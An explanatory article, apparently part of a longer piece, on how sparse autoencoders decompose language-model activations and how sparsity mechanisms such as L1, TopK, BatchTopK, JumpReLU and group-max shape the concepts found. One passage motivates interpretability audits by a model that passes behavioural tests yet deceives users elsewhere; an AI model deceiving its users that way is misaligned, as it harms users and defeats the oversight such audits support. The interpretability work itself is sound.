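# Do sparsity mechanisms in sparse autoencoders decide which concepts a model appears to have?

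## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what is claimed when it "finds" a concept?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each item corresponds to something recognisable, such as Arabic script or legal citations. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. Since 2023, researchers have applied it widely to language models, the networks behind chatbots.

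A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, the vector passed between layers has 512 entries. Reading the entries one at a time reveals little. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one unit, or neuron, in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

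In some parts of a network, nothing ties what the network represents to the individual coordinates of its vectors. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could apply a random linear transformation to a word's vector, undo it in the weights that follow, and have exactly the same model.

### Features as directions

The usual alternative to the neuron is a direction in the space of activation vectors. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a variable (that the text is in French, say) by adding a multiple of a fixed direction to the activation vector. In symbols,

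$$x \approx \sum_j f_j\, g_j,$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $g_j$ is the direction for feature $j$, and $f_j$ is a number giving how strongly that feature is present. "Feature" here means a variable that the network is hypothesised to represent. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage and colleagues also give an engineering reason to expect directions: a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a direction in one step.

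In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version says that directions are the best representation of every concept, and the weak version says this of only some concepts. They find good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, and treat linearity as a useful approximation. Sparse autoencoders assume something close to the strong version, because they can represent a feature only as a direction.

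A space with 512 dimensions has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model plausibly represents far more than 512 features. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. This is feasible because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The overlap causes interference, so one active feature looks like faint activity in the features whose directions overlap with its own.

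*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how superposition can store more features than dimensions with little error. Two features, each independently on (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise off (0), are stored in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A simple nonlinear read-out treats a positive $h$ as the first feature and a negative $h$ as the second. It fails only when both features are on and cancel, which happens with probability $p^2$. If each feature is on 1% of the time, the read-out fails 0.01% of the time and captures about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear read-out captures at most half, however rare the features are. So superposition works when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, and the read-out is nonlinear.

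Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in small networks trained on artificial data. A network with two dimensions for five features kept only the two most important features when the data was dense. When the data was sparse enough, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, and autoencoder-type methods can find interpretable directions even when it is absent.

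### The autoencoder and its loss

If activation vectors really are sums of a few feature directions, one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of vectors. An SAE does this in two steps. Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries, and let $m$ be the number of hidden units in the autoencoder, usually several times larger than $n$. Each hidden unit is a latent. The encoder computes

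$$a = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(a).$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix of learned weights with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, while $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets. The entries of $a$ are the pre-activations, one score per latent. The function $\sigma$ turns scores into final activations $z$. In the first SAEs for language models it was the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

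$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i.$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction in activation space that belongs to latent $i$. The full set of these directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make the following loss small, on average over the sample:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} |z_i|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second, the L1 penalty, is the total activation of the latents multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Penalizing the *number* of active latents would be closer to what researchers want, but that count changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Halving every $z_i$ and doubling the length of every $d_i$ would leave $\hat{x}$ unchanged but halve the L1 penalty, so designers usually fix each $d_i$ at length one.

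A sparsity mechanism is the part of the design that keeps most latents at zero. The L1 penalty together with the ReLU is one example, and later designs use other rules. For all of these designs, researchers commonly report explained variance, which is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the reconstruction captures, and L0, which is the average number of latents active on an input.

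Reconstruction loss alone can't determine which directions a sparse autoencoder uses to describe a vector, because an overcomplete dictionary, one with more directions than dimensions, can rebuild the same vector in infinitely many ways. For example, take three directions in a plane, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, of equal length and at 120 degrees to one another. They sum to zero, so the vector $d_1$ can be written as $1 \cdot d_1$, as $2d_1 + d_2 + d_3$, or as $1.5d_1 + 0.5d_2 + 0.5d_3$, all with zero reconstruction loss. The L1 penalty favors the first description because its coefficients sum to 1, while those of the other two sum to 4 and 2.5.

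In practice the dictionary is also unknown, so even more solutions are possible. With twice as many latents as dimensions and no sparsity term, an autoencoder could give each neuron one latent for its positive values and one for its negative values. It would reconstruct the activations perfectly but reveal nothing new about them.

Sparsity is thus the analyst's assumption. If the activity in the three-direction example had truly come from strengths of 2, 1 and 1, the sparse answer would be wrong, and the analyst could not detect the error from the vector alone. Bricken and colleagues justify the assumption by the old conjecture that the hidden causes of natural data are mostly sparse, and by the toy-model result that sparse features are the ones a network can store in superposition. These are reasons to prefer few active latents, but they don't favor any particular way of enforcing sparsity.

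### From image patches to language models

The idea is older than its use on language models. In 1996, Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* modelled 16-by-16-pixel patches of nature photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns. The method minimized squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many coefficients. The learned patterns were small, oriented and edge-like, similar to those that excite cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals. On artificial images with known sparse components, the method recovered those components.

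They also tried three different formulas for the sparseness penalty, including the absolute value used in the L1 penalty, and found "qualitatively similar results". This early result is encouraging because it suggests that the choice of penalty may not shape the findings. But all three penalties were smooth or nearly smooth and were used in the same algorithm, and edges in photographs vary far less than the contents of a language model. A year later, Olshausen and Field (1997) focused on the overcomplete case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*.

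Classical methods of this kind search for the best coefficients separately for each input, which is too slow for the billions of vectors that a language model produces. An SAE replaces the search with an encoder that computes the coefficients in a single pass. Bricken and colleagues saw a second advantage in the encoder's limited power, because a more powerful search might find features that are mathematically present in the activations but that the network's own simple layers cannot extract.

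Two groups applied SAEs to language models in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on two Pythia models. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons.

### Three claims about one latent

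Papers in this field often use "feature" both for a latent and for what the latent is supposed to represent. Here, a latent is a part of the autoencoder that anyone can inspect, while a feature is a variable in the studied model whose existence is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information", which may have no name in any human language. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature" and were fully satisfied with none. They did not want to require that humans understand a feature, since a protein-folding network might use a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. They settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron as their working definition, and they admit this definition is slightly circular.

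The statement that an autoencoder "found a concept for Arabic script" can therefore mean at least three things. The Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied in detail shows how the evidence for each differs.

The weakest claim is that the latent is a useful description of the network's activity. In one study, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the data but 81% of the tokens on which one latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Researchers automate the test when there are many latents. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write a description of each latent from sample texts, then use that description to predict where the latent would be active. On average, their latents scored well above neurons and several standard alternatives, though the advantage shrank in later layers and individual scores were often modest. High scores are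 also easier to get than they seem, since Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points come close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

A stronger claim is that the latent's direction matches one the network uses. An SAE is trained only on activation vectors, so, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge, a latent might reflect a pattern in the text that plays no part in the network's computation. They tested this by subtracting the latent's contribution while the network ran, and the network's predictions of Arabic text got worse. Cunningham and colleagues ran a related test on sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the model must supply a name. They edited the activations along the dictionary's directions to make the model answer as if the sentence had contained a different name. This took fewer edits than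 with principal components, a standard non-sparse decomposition, but a dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. The sparser dictionaries also reconstructed the activations less accurately, which limited how closely the edits could reproduce the target output.

The strongest claim, an ontology claim, is that the latent corresponds to a concept the model itself represents. Interventions do not establish this. The Arabic latent stayed at zero on several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different latent was active. When a character spanned two tokens, the Arabic latent was active only on the second, and another latent was active on the first. A person would call all of this Arabic script, but the network might represent it with one variable, several narrow ones, or something continuous that the autoencoder has cut into pieces. Subtracting the latent would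 damage Arabic predictions in every case. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that finding a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests does not show that this direction is the only or the complete representation of refusal.

Shi and colleagues draw finer distinctions, with six levels of claim, and warn that a claim at one level does not always imply the one below it. In particular, one may be able to read a feature's value accurately from the activations even when the data do not determine its direction.

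Researchers have differed in how much they claim. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that activations are sums of unknown "ground truth network features", and aimed for a dictionary containing a close match to each. Such a dictionary could still contain many extra latents that match nothing. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". However, in a second network, trained from a different random start, they found a latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the Arabic latent, and they took such matches to suggest that features have some existence beyond a single model. The matches are evidence against pure accident, but both dictionaries came from the same kind of autoencoder with the same penalty, so the agreement could be partly due to the shared method.

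Doubts about the strongest claim have continued. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) identifies a tension in the work of Anthropic, the AI company where Bricken and colleagues did their research. Anthropic distinguishes extracted features from human concepts, yet relies on the two matching. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) considers what would follow if the strongest claim were true. The features would form a basic lexicon, and the meaning of "king" in a model would combine features such as masculine, royal and leader. This would challenge holism, the view that a word's meaning lies in its relations to all other words, though Grindrod argues that holism can survive.

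### The hope of a complete list

The strongest claim matters because some researchers planned to use it to check whether models are safe. Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to "identify and enumerate over all features" in a model. Behavioural tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try, and a model that behaves well on all of them may still deceive its users in other situations. With a full inventory of the model's internal variables, an auditor could make statements about everything the model can compute, including dangers nobody had thought to test for. They had in mind statements such as that no deception-related feature takes part in certain computations. They did not aim to show that a model has no "deception" feature at all, since any model that understands people will represent deception.

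In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) gave "a model will never lie" as an example of the kind of guarantee needed for safety, and suggested that a complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over". He called this a "vague, highly speculative idea".

A check of this kind needs the third claim to hold for the whole dictionary at once. A latent that describes activity well can help an auditor notice something, but to conclude that something is *absent*, the auditor must know that the dictionary lists the model's own concepts and omits none. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, observe that the hope appears to presuppose a "unique, objective decomposition" of the network. They found that the latents change with the random starting point of training, so they recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically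 useful decomposition" instead.

Every dictionary depends on a sparsity mechanism, which is chosen deliberately, unlike the random starting point of training. Does that choice help decide which concepts a model appears to have? If so, is there still a fact about the model's own concepts that a better method could find, and what would a decomposition have to look like to be independent of the rule that produced it?

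## How does each mechanism choose which latents stay active?

Almost all sparse autoencoders for language models use the encoder and decoder described above. They differ in how they set most of the pre-activations (the latents' scores) to zero before decoding, and in whether the training loss contains a sparsity penalty.

A small example with six latents makes the differences concrete. Two activation vectors, A and B, produce these pre-activations:

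$$A = (3.0,\ 2.4,\ 0.8,\ 0.5,\ 0.3,\ -1.0)$$
$$B = (2.9,\ 2.7,\ 2.6,\ 0.2,\ 0.1,\ -1.0)$$

A has two high scores, while B has three that are almost equal. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the six decoder directions are perpendicular and have length one (an orthonormal dictionary), and that each score is the exact amount of its direction in the vector. Real dictionaries are overcomplete, so their directions overlap. Real encoders also adapt to their sparsity mechanism during training, whereas here we apply different rules to the same fixed scores.

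### ReLU with an L1 penalty

The first SAEs for language models used the ReLU, $z_i = \max(0, a_i)$, and added the L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_i |z_i|$, to the reconstruction loss.

The ReLU alone removes only negative scores, which would leave five of the six latents active on both inputs. The L1 penalty removes the weak positive scores. It increases the loss in proportion to total activation, so training lowers the encoder's offsets until these scores fall below zero.

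The penalty has a side effect, which is easiest to derive for an orthonormal dictionary. Take half the squared error plus 0.6 times the L1 norm:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_i z_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + 0.6 \sum_i |z_i|.$$

Write $s_i$ for the amount of direction $d_i$ in $x$. Because the directions are perpendicular and of length one, the squared error splits into one term per latent, and each $z_i$ can be chosen separately. For $z_i \geq 0$, the quantity to minimize is

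$$\tfrac{1}{2}(s_i - z_i)^2 + 0.6\, z_i.$$

Its derivative is $z_i - s_i + 0.6$, which is zero at $z_i = s_i - 0.6$. If $s_i$ is below 0.6, that value is negative, and the best permitted choice is zero. The solution is therefore

$$z_i = \max(0,\ s_i - 0.6).$$

A ReLU encoder can do this exactly if each latent has an offset of $-0.6$. Input A then becomes (2.4, 1.8, 0.2, 0, 0, 0) and B becomes (2.3, 2.1, 2.0, 0, 0, 0). The usual training loss has no factor of one half, so the same subtraction requires $\lambda = 1.2$ under that loss.

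The subtraction removes the weak scores but leaves every surviving score 0.6 too low, an effect researchers call shrinkage. Because the subtraction is the same for all latents, A's strongest score loses 20% of its value, while its score of 0.8 loses 75%. Some later SAEs weight each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. This removes the need to fix those lengths at one, but larger activations still incur a larger penalty.

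In a real dictionary the directions overlap and shrinkage is less uniform. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured shrinkage in SAEs trained on language models. For each input, they kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and searched for the non-negative activations that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the better activations were larger on average, as shrinkage predicts. In SAEs trained with TopK, which has no such penalty, the corrections were smaller and were not consistently upward or downward. However, correcting the activations closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two kinds of SAE. The rest must come from which latents are active or from the directions in the dictionary, and those differences matter more than shrinkage for which concepts a model appears to have.

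*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains why researchers can't fix shrinkage simply by weakening the penalty. A latent's pre-activation is often slightly positive even when the corresponding feature is absent. With a high offset, the ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the offset screens them out but also lowers the activation whenever the feature is present. The offset therefore controls both whether a latent is active and how strongly, and the later mechanisms separate the two.

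### TopK

TopK keeps a fixed number of latents on every input and leaves their scores unchanged:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest of } a_1, \dots, a_m, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Makhzani and Frey introduced the TopK rule in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used it to train SAEs with up to 16 million latents on the activations of language models as large as GPT-4. They wanted to eliminate shrinkage and make sparsity easier to set. With an L1 penalty, a researcher who wants an L0 of 32 has to train several SAEs with different values of $\lambda$ and see which comes closest. With TopK, the researcher sets $k = 32$. No sparsity penalty is necessary, so the main loss is just the reconstruction error.

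With $k = 2$, A becomes (3.0, 2.4, 0, 0, 0, 0) and B becomes (2.9, 2.7, 0, 0, 0, 0). The remaining scores keep their full size, but B loses its 2.6, which is only 0.1 below the 2.7 it keeps and higher than the 2.4 that A keeps. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that forcing exactly $k$ latents on every token is "likely suboptimal" and would prefer to constrain only the average number per token.

"Largest" here refers to the signed score, so with $k = 3$, A's third place would go to 0.8, even though $-1.0$ is larger in absolute value. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) explains that a latent with a negative activation would add the opposite of its own direction to the reconstruction and would no longer have one fixed meaning. Many implementations also apply a ReLU. Gao and colleagues found that it made no visible difference to training, because the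 $k$ largest scores are almost always positive when $k$ is reasonable.

In a TopK SAE, only the selected latents affect the reconstruction, so only they receive a gradient. A latent that is never selected never improves, and researchers call it dead. L1-trained SAEs also have dead latents, but the problem grows with dictionary size, and Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die in runs without countermeasures. To prevent this, they initialized the encoder matrix to the transpose of the decoder matrix, so that each latent initially responds to its own direction. They also added an auxiliary loss that trains the highest-scoring dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. In their largest SAE, only 7% of latents were dead. The latents in a TopK dictionary therefore depend on both the selection rule and the methods used to prevent dead latents.

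Hard budgets and penalties can also be combined. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), a study of SAEs for image models, applies sparsity penalties to the activations before the TopK step, so training also affects the scores of latents that the budget would discard.

### BatchTopK

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the budget but shared it among inputs. During training, an SAE processes inputs in batches. If a batch contains $n$ inputs and $a_{ij}$ is the score of latent $j$ on input $i$, then

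$$z_{ij} = \begin{cases} a_{ij} & \text{if } a_{ij} \text{ is among the } nk \text{ largest scores in the whole batch,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An input can now have more than $k$ active latents if another has fewer. In the example, $n = 2$ and $k = 2$, so the mechanism keeps the $nk = 4$ largest of the twelve scores, which are 3.0, 2.9, 2.7 and 2.6. A keeps one latent and becomes (3.0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), while B keeps three and becomes (2.9, 2.7, 2.6, 0, 0, 0), so the average is still two active latents per input.

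BatchTopK restores what B lost, but it drops A's 2.4 only because B is in the same batch. If the batch had consisted of two copies of A, both would have kept their 3.0 and their 2.4. Bussmann and colleagues used batches of 4,096, so the cutoff probably varied much less between batches than in this example. It would still be awkward for the description of one sentence to depend on which other sentences were processed with it, so after training they replace the shared budget with a fixed threshold. They average the smallest surviving activation from each of many batches, then keep every score above that average.

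The number of active latents, which was free to vary between inputs, ranged widely, from only one on some inputs to more than 80 on others. Many of the inputs with very few active latents were the marker that opens every text, which carries little information. TopK would have activated the same fixed number of latents on this marker as on any other input.

Other mechanisms distribute active latents differently. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes Feature Choice SAEs, in which each latent must be active on a fixed number of tokens, and Mutual Choice SAEs, which limit only the total number of activations across tokens and latents. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) gives each token a single limit on active latents, shared across the model's layers. It uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a component's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input.

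### JumpReLU

A threshold can also be part of training from the start. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$:

$$z_i = a_i\, H(a_i - \theta_i),$$

where the step function $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a score below it becomes zero. With every threshold at 0.7, A becomes (3.0, 2.4, 0.8, 0, 0, 0) and B becomes (2.9, 2.7, 2.6, 0, 0, 0). Neither input affects the other, and the number of active latents can vary.

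Gated SAEs, which Rajamanoharan and others had introduced a few months earlier, already used one computation, the gate, to decide which latents are active and another to estimate their activations. If the two share weights, the result is equivalent to a JumpReLU. But Gated SAEs still relied on an L1 penalty and needed an auxiliary loss to train the gate.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues dropped both and penalized the number of active latents directly:

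$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero entries in $z$. In an orthonormal dictionary the consequence is easy to work out. Dropping a score $s$ adds $s^2$ to the squared error, and keeping it costs $\lambda$, however large it is. It pays to keep the score when $s^2 > \lambda$, so the best threshold is $\sqrt{\lambda}$. The threshold of 0.7 in the example corresponds to $\lambda = 0.49$. Since a latent costs the same at 3.0 as at 0.8, the penalty gives no reason to shrink either.

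The thresholds are difficult to train. Training makes small changes to a network's parameters in whichever direction reduces the loss. If a threshold moves from 0.70 to 0.71, the loss stays the same unless a score in the batch lies between those values, in which case the loss jumps. The gradient with respect to the threshold is therefore zero almost everywhere, so ordinary training would leave the thresholds where they started.

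Rajamanoharan and colleagues observed that the *average* loss over all possible inputs does change smoothly, because a small increase in the threshold switches the latent off on a small fraction of inputs. They derived the gradient of this average:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[\, 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, a_i = \theta_i \big] - \lambda \Big)\, p_i(\theta_i).$$

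The expectation inside the brackets is the reconstruction error that switching the latent off would add, averaged over inputs whose score is exactly at the threshold. $\lambda$ is the penalty that switching it off would remove, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of inputs at the threshold. Training raises the threshold when the added error is less than $\lambda$ and lowers it when the added error is greater.

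In a finite batch, no score will lie exactly at the threshold, so the method uses scores within a narrow window around it. With a window of width 0.3 around 0.7, the third latent's score of 0.8 on A would contribute to the estimate, but its score of 2.6 on B would not. This is called a straight-through estimator, and it replaces the step's true derivative, which is useless here, with an invented one that is nonzero inside the window. If the window is too narrow, it contains few scores and the estimates are noisy, but if it is too wide, it includes scores that are not borderline. A width of 0.001 worked well in experiments on data scaled to a mean square of one.

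In JumpReLU, the L0 penalty directly adjusts only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights are trained on reconstruction error alone, as in TopK, so sparsity affects them only indirectly, through the selection of active latents. JumpReLU also takes less compute to run than TopK because it treats each score separately and needs no sorting. But as with the L1 penalty, researchers have to choose $\lambda$ and then measure the resulting L0. Bussmann and colleagues point out that reaching a particular L0 therefore takes several training runs.

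### Group-max

Group-max divides the list of latents into $k$ consecutive groups of equal size and keeps the largest score in each group. If $G(i)$ is the group that contains latent $i$, then

$$z_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i = \max_{j \in G(i)} a_j, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Pairing consecutive latents splits the six in the example into three groups, and only the higher score in each group is kept. In A, the pairs are (3.0, 2.4), (0.8, 0.5) and (0.3, $-1.0$), which leaves (3.0, 0, 0.8, 0, 0.3, 0). The second-highest score, 2.4, is set to zero even though the second-lowest, 0.3, is kept. B becomes (2.9, 0, 2.6, 0, 0.1, 0), with 2.7 set to zero because it is paired with 2.9.

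The outcome depends on where each latent stands in the list. If the second and sixth latents swapped places, A would keep 3.0, 0.8 and 2.4. With the other four mechanisms, the order of the latents makes no difference. A trained SAE could learn to put latents that are often active together in different groups, so the damage to A and B exaggerates what would happen in practice, but two latents in one group can never be active on the same input. (Group-max selects one latent within a group, and differs in this from methods that keep or drop a whole group at once.)

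The rule, called GroupMax, comes from Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*. They wanted to train autoencoders whose activations can only be 0 or 1 using Gumbel-softmax, a technique for training a network through a random choice among categories. Training was sometimes unstable when they combined Gumbel-softmax with TopK. They replaced TopK with one choice per group, which solved the problem, but they were not trying to correct TopK's choice of latents.

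EleutherAI, the research group where Quirke and Belrose work, also offers GroupMax for ordinary, non-binary SAEs in its open-source training library. The library's documentation, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, lists GroupMax under "Experimental features" without defining it. The library uses TopK by default, and its developers do not plan to support the L1 penalty, which they consider inferior.

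No published study appears to have compared group-max with TopK while keeping everything else the same. In the closest comparison, Quirke and colleagues tested transcoders with $k = 32$ on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. They used sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents can predict whether a text contains a given concept. In four layers, from early to late, binary transcoders with GroupMax scored 69.5, 67.6, 68.7 and 76.8, binary transcoders with TopK scored 64.5, 66.9, 68.2 and 76.4, and ordinary TopK transcoders scored 69.4, 60.3, 64.7 and 74.7. Except in the earliest layer, the two binary versions differ by less than one point, which is within the reported error. Only the GroupMax version used Gumbel-softmax, so even the larger difference in the earliest layer is weak evidence about group-max itself.

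Codes with one winner per group have a longer history outside language-model interpretability. *Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026) studies an image autoencoder that follows a 2017 proposal by Jang and others. The autoencoder divides its hidden units into groups and treats each group as a choice among categories. During training, it adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each unit's score, and the unit with the highest total wins. If a group has two units with scores of 3.0 and 2.4, the higher-scoring unit wins about 65% of the time. To compute gradients, the autoencoder replaces the all-or-nothing choice with weights that sum to one, so the losing units receive a gradient too.

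The winner's activation is always 1, whatever its score. In the example, A and B would both become (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) once the noise is removed after training, so the decoder would receive the same input for both. The same few units may also win on almost every input while the rest go unused, so Ramos and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the average use of the units in each group towards equality. A stronger penalty makes use more even but worsens reconstruction.

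### The five results together

The table gives the results for both inputs, with the squared reconstruction error in the orthonormal dictionary. Every error includes 1.0 because none of the mechanisms keeps the score of $-1.0$.

| Mechanism | A | B | Active latents (A, B) | Squared error (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1, subtracting 0.6 | (2.4, 1.8, 0.2, 0, 0, 0) | (2.3, 2.1, 2.0, 0, 0, 0) | 3, 3 | 2.42, 2.13 |
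| TopK, $k = 2$ | (3.0, 2.4, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (2.9, 2.7, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2, 2 | 1.98, 7.81 |
| BatchTopK, shared budget of 4 | (3.0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (2.9, 2.7, 2.6, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 3 | 7.74, 1.05 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.7 | (3.0, 2.4, 0.8, 0, 0, 0) | (2.9, 2.7, 2.6, 0, 0, 0) | 3, 3 | 1.34, 1.05 |
| Group-max, pairs | (3.0, 0, 0.8, 0, 0.3, 0) | (2.9, 0, 2.6, 0, 0.1, 0) | 3, 3 | 7.01, 8.33 |

The L1 penalty and JumpReLU activate the same latents here, so their errors differ only because the L1 penalty shrinks the activations. TopK and BatchTopK both keep four activations in total across the two inputs. BatchTopK has a lower total error (8.79, against 9.79 for TopK) because it keeps input B's activation of 2.6 instead of input A's activation of 2.4.

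Some of the other differences between the results come from the settings. TopK with $k = 3$ would give the same results as JumpReLU, and JumpReLU with a threshold of 2.5 would give the same results as BatchTopK. No single threshold, budget or L1 penalty would reproduce the group-max results, which drop A's 2.4 but keep its 0.3. JumpReLU could match them with a separate threshold for each latent. A fair comparison of mechanisms therefore has to hold L0 constant, which is hard when only some mechanisms let the researcher set it. Bussmann and colleagues criticize the JumpReLU evaluation for comparing SAEs with substantially different L0.

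Published comparisons of reconstruction quality also disagree somewhat. Gao and colleagues found that TopK performed best overall, ahead of ReLU with L1 and of ProLU, a close relative of JumpReLU that is trained differently. On Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU at least as good as TopK and consistently better than Gated SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than both TopK and JumpReLU on two smaller models. But when they fed the reconstructions back into the larger of the two, Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU harmed the model's predictions less than BatchTopK did, except at the smallest budget. Each group's method did well in its own tests, which suggests that the differences among these newer mechanisms are small and sensitive to the details of training.

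Better reconstruction at the same L0 also doesn't guarantee better latents. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an autoencoder with unlimited latents could assign one to every point in activation space and reconstruct each vector perfectly with $k = 1$, while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

### Changing the rule after training

A researcher can train an SAE with one rule and use it with another, as BatchTopK does by design. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) describes how the TopK SAEs in SAEBench, a public collection of SAEs and tests, come with a stored threshold, which is the average of the $k$-th largest score over many tokens. In the example with $k = 2$, the threshold would be 2.55, the average of 2.4 and 2.7. Applying it would leave A with one active latent and B with three, whereas TopK keeps two for each.

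Gao and colleagues tested the effect of changing the activation rule after training. When they allowed slightly more active latents in TopK SAEs than during training, reconstruction improved a little. Allowing many more made it substantially worse, which they interpret as a kind of overfitting to the training value of $k$. Adding a second reconstruction loss at $4k$, with a weight of one eighth, largely fixed this but made reconstruction at $k$ slightly worse. With the added loss, keeping a fixed number of latents and applying a fixed threshold also gave almost the same reconstruction quality. For SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, it was sometimes better to train with a weak penalty and apply TopK or a threshold afterwards than to train with a penalty strong enough to give similar sparsity. Which latents appear active on an input can thus depend on both the rule used in training and the rule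 applied afterwards.

Yin and colleagues let training choose the activation function. They copy the weights of a trained ReLU, TopK or JumpReLU SAE and replace its activation function with a ratio of two polynomials with learned coefficients. They then continue training all the weights while holding the average L0 at its old value. Reconstruction improved on all three language models they tested and for all three starting mechanisms. The change adds only 20 numbers to each SAE because all latents share one learned curve.

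## What does each mechanism assume about how concepts are arranged?

Researchers say that a sparsity mechanism "assumes" an arrangement of concepts when its latents can match concepts one to one only if the activation vectors are arranged that way. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) derived such assumptions for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK, then trained SAEs on data that violated them. They conclude that switching mechanisms can reveal new concepts or hide previously visible ones.

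### The encoder as a projection

Hindupur and colleagues describe the step from the scores $a$ to the activations $z$ as an orthogonal projection, which moves $a$ to the nearest point in a permitted set $S$:

$$z = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \lVert \pi - a \rVert^2.$$

For the ReLU, $S$ contains every vector without negative entries. For TopK, it contains every vector with at most $k$ positive entries and no negative ones. In the worked example, input A has the scores (3.0, 2.4, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, $-1.0$). The nearest vector without negative entries replaces $-1.0$ with 0 and keeps the other scores. The nearest vector with at most two positive entries and no negative ones is (3.0, 2.4, 0, 0, 0, 0), at a squared distance of 1.98. Keeping any other two scores would increase the distance. JumpReLU combines a ReLU, which subtracts the threshold from the score, with a step function, which then adds the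 threshold back if the score exceeded it. With a threshold of 0.7, a score of 3.0 becomes 2.3 and then 3.0 again.

Training an SAE thus involves two nested problems. The outer problem is to find a dictionary that gives a low loss, and the inner problem limits the codes to the set $S$ that the encoder can produce. Two SAEs with different sets $S$ may therefore learn different dictionaries from the same data.

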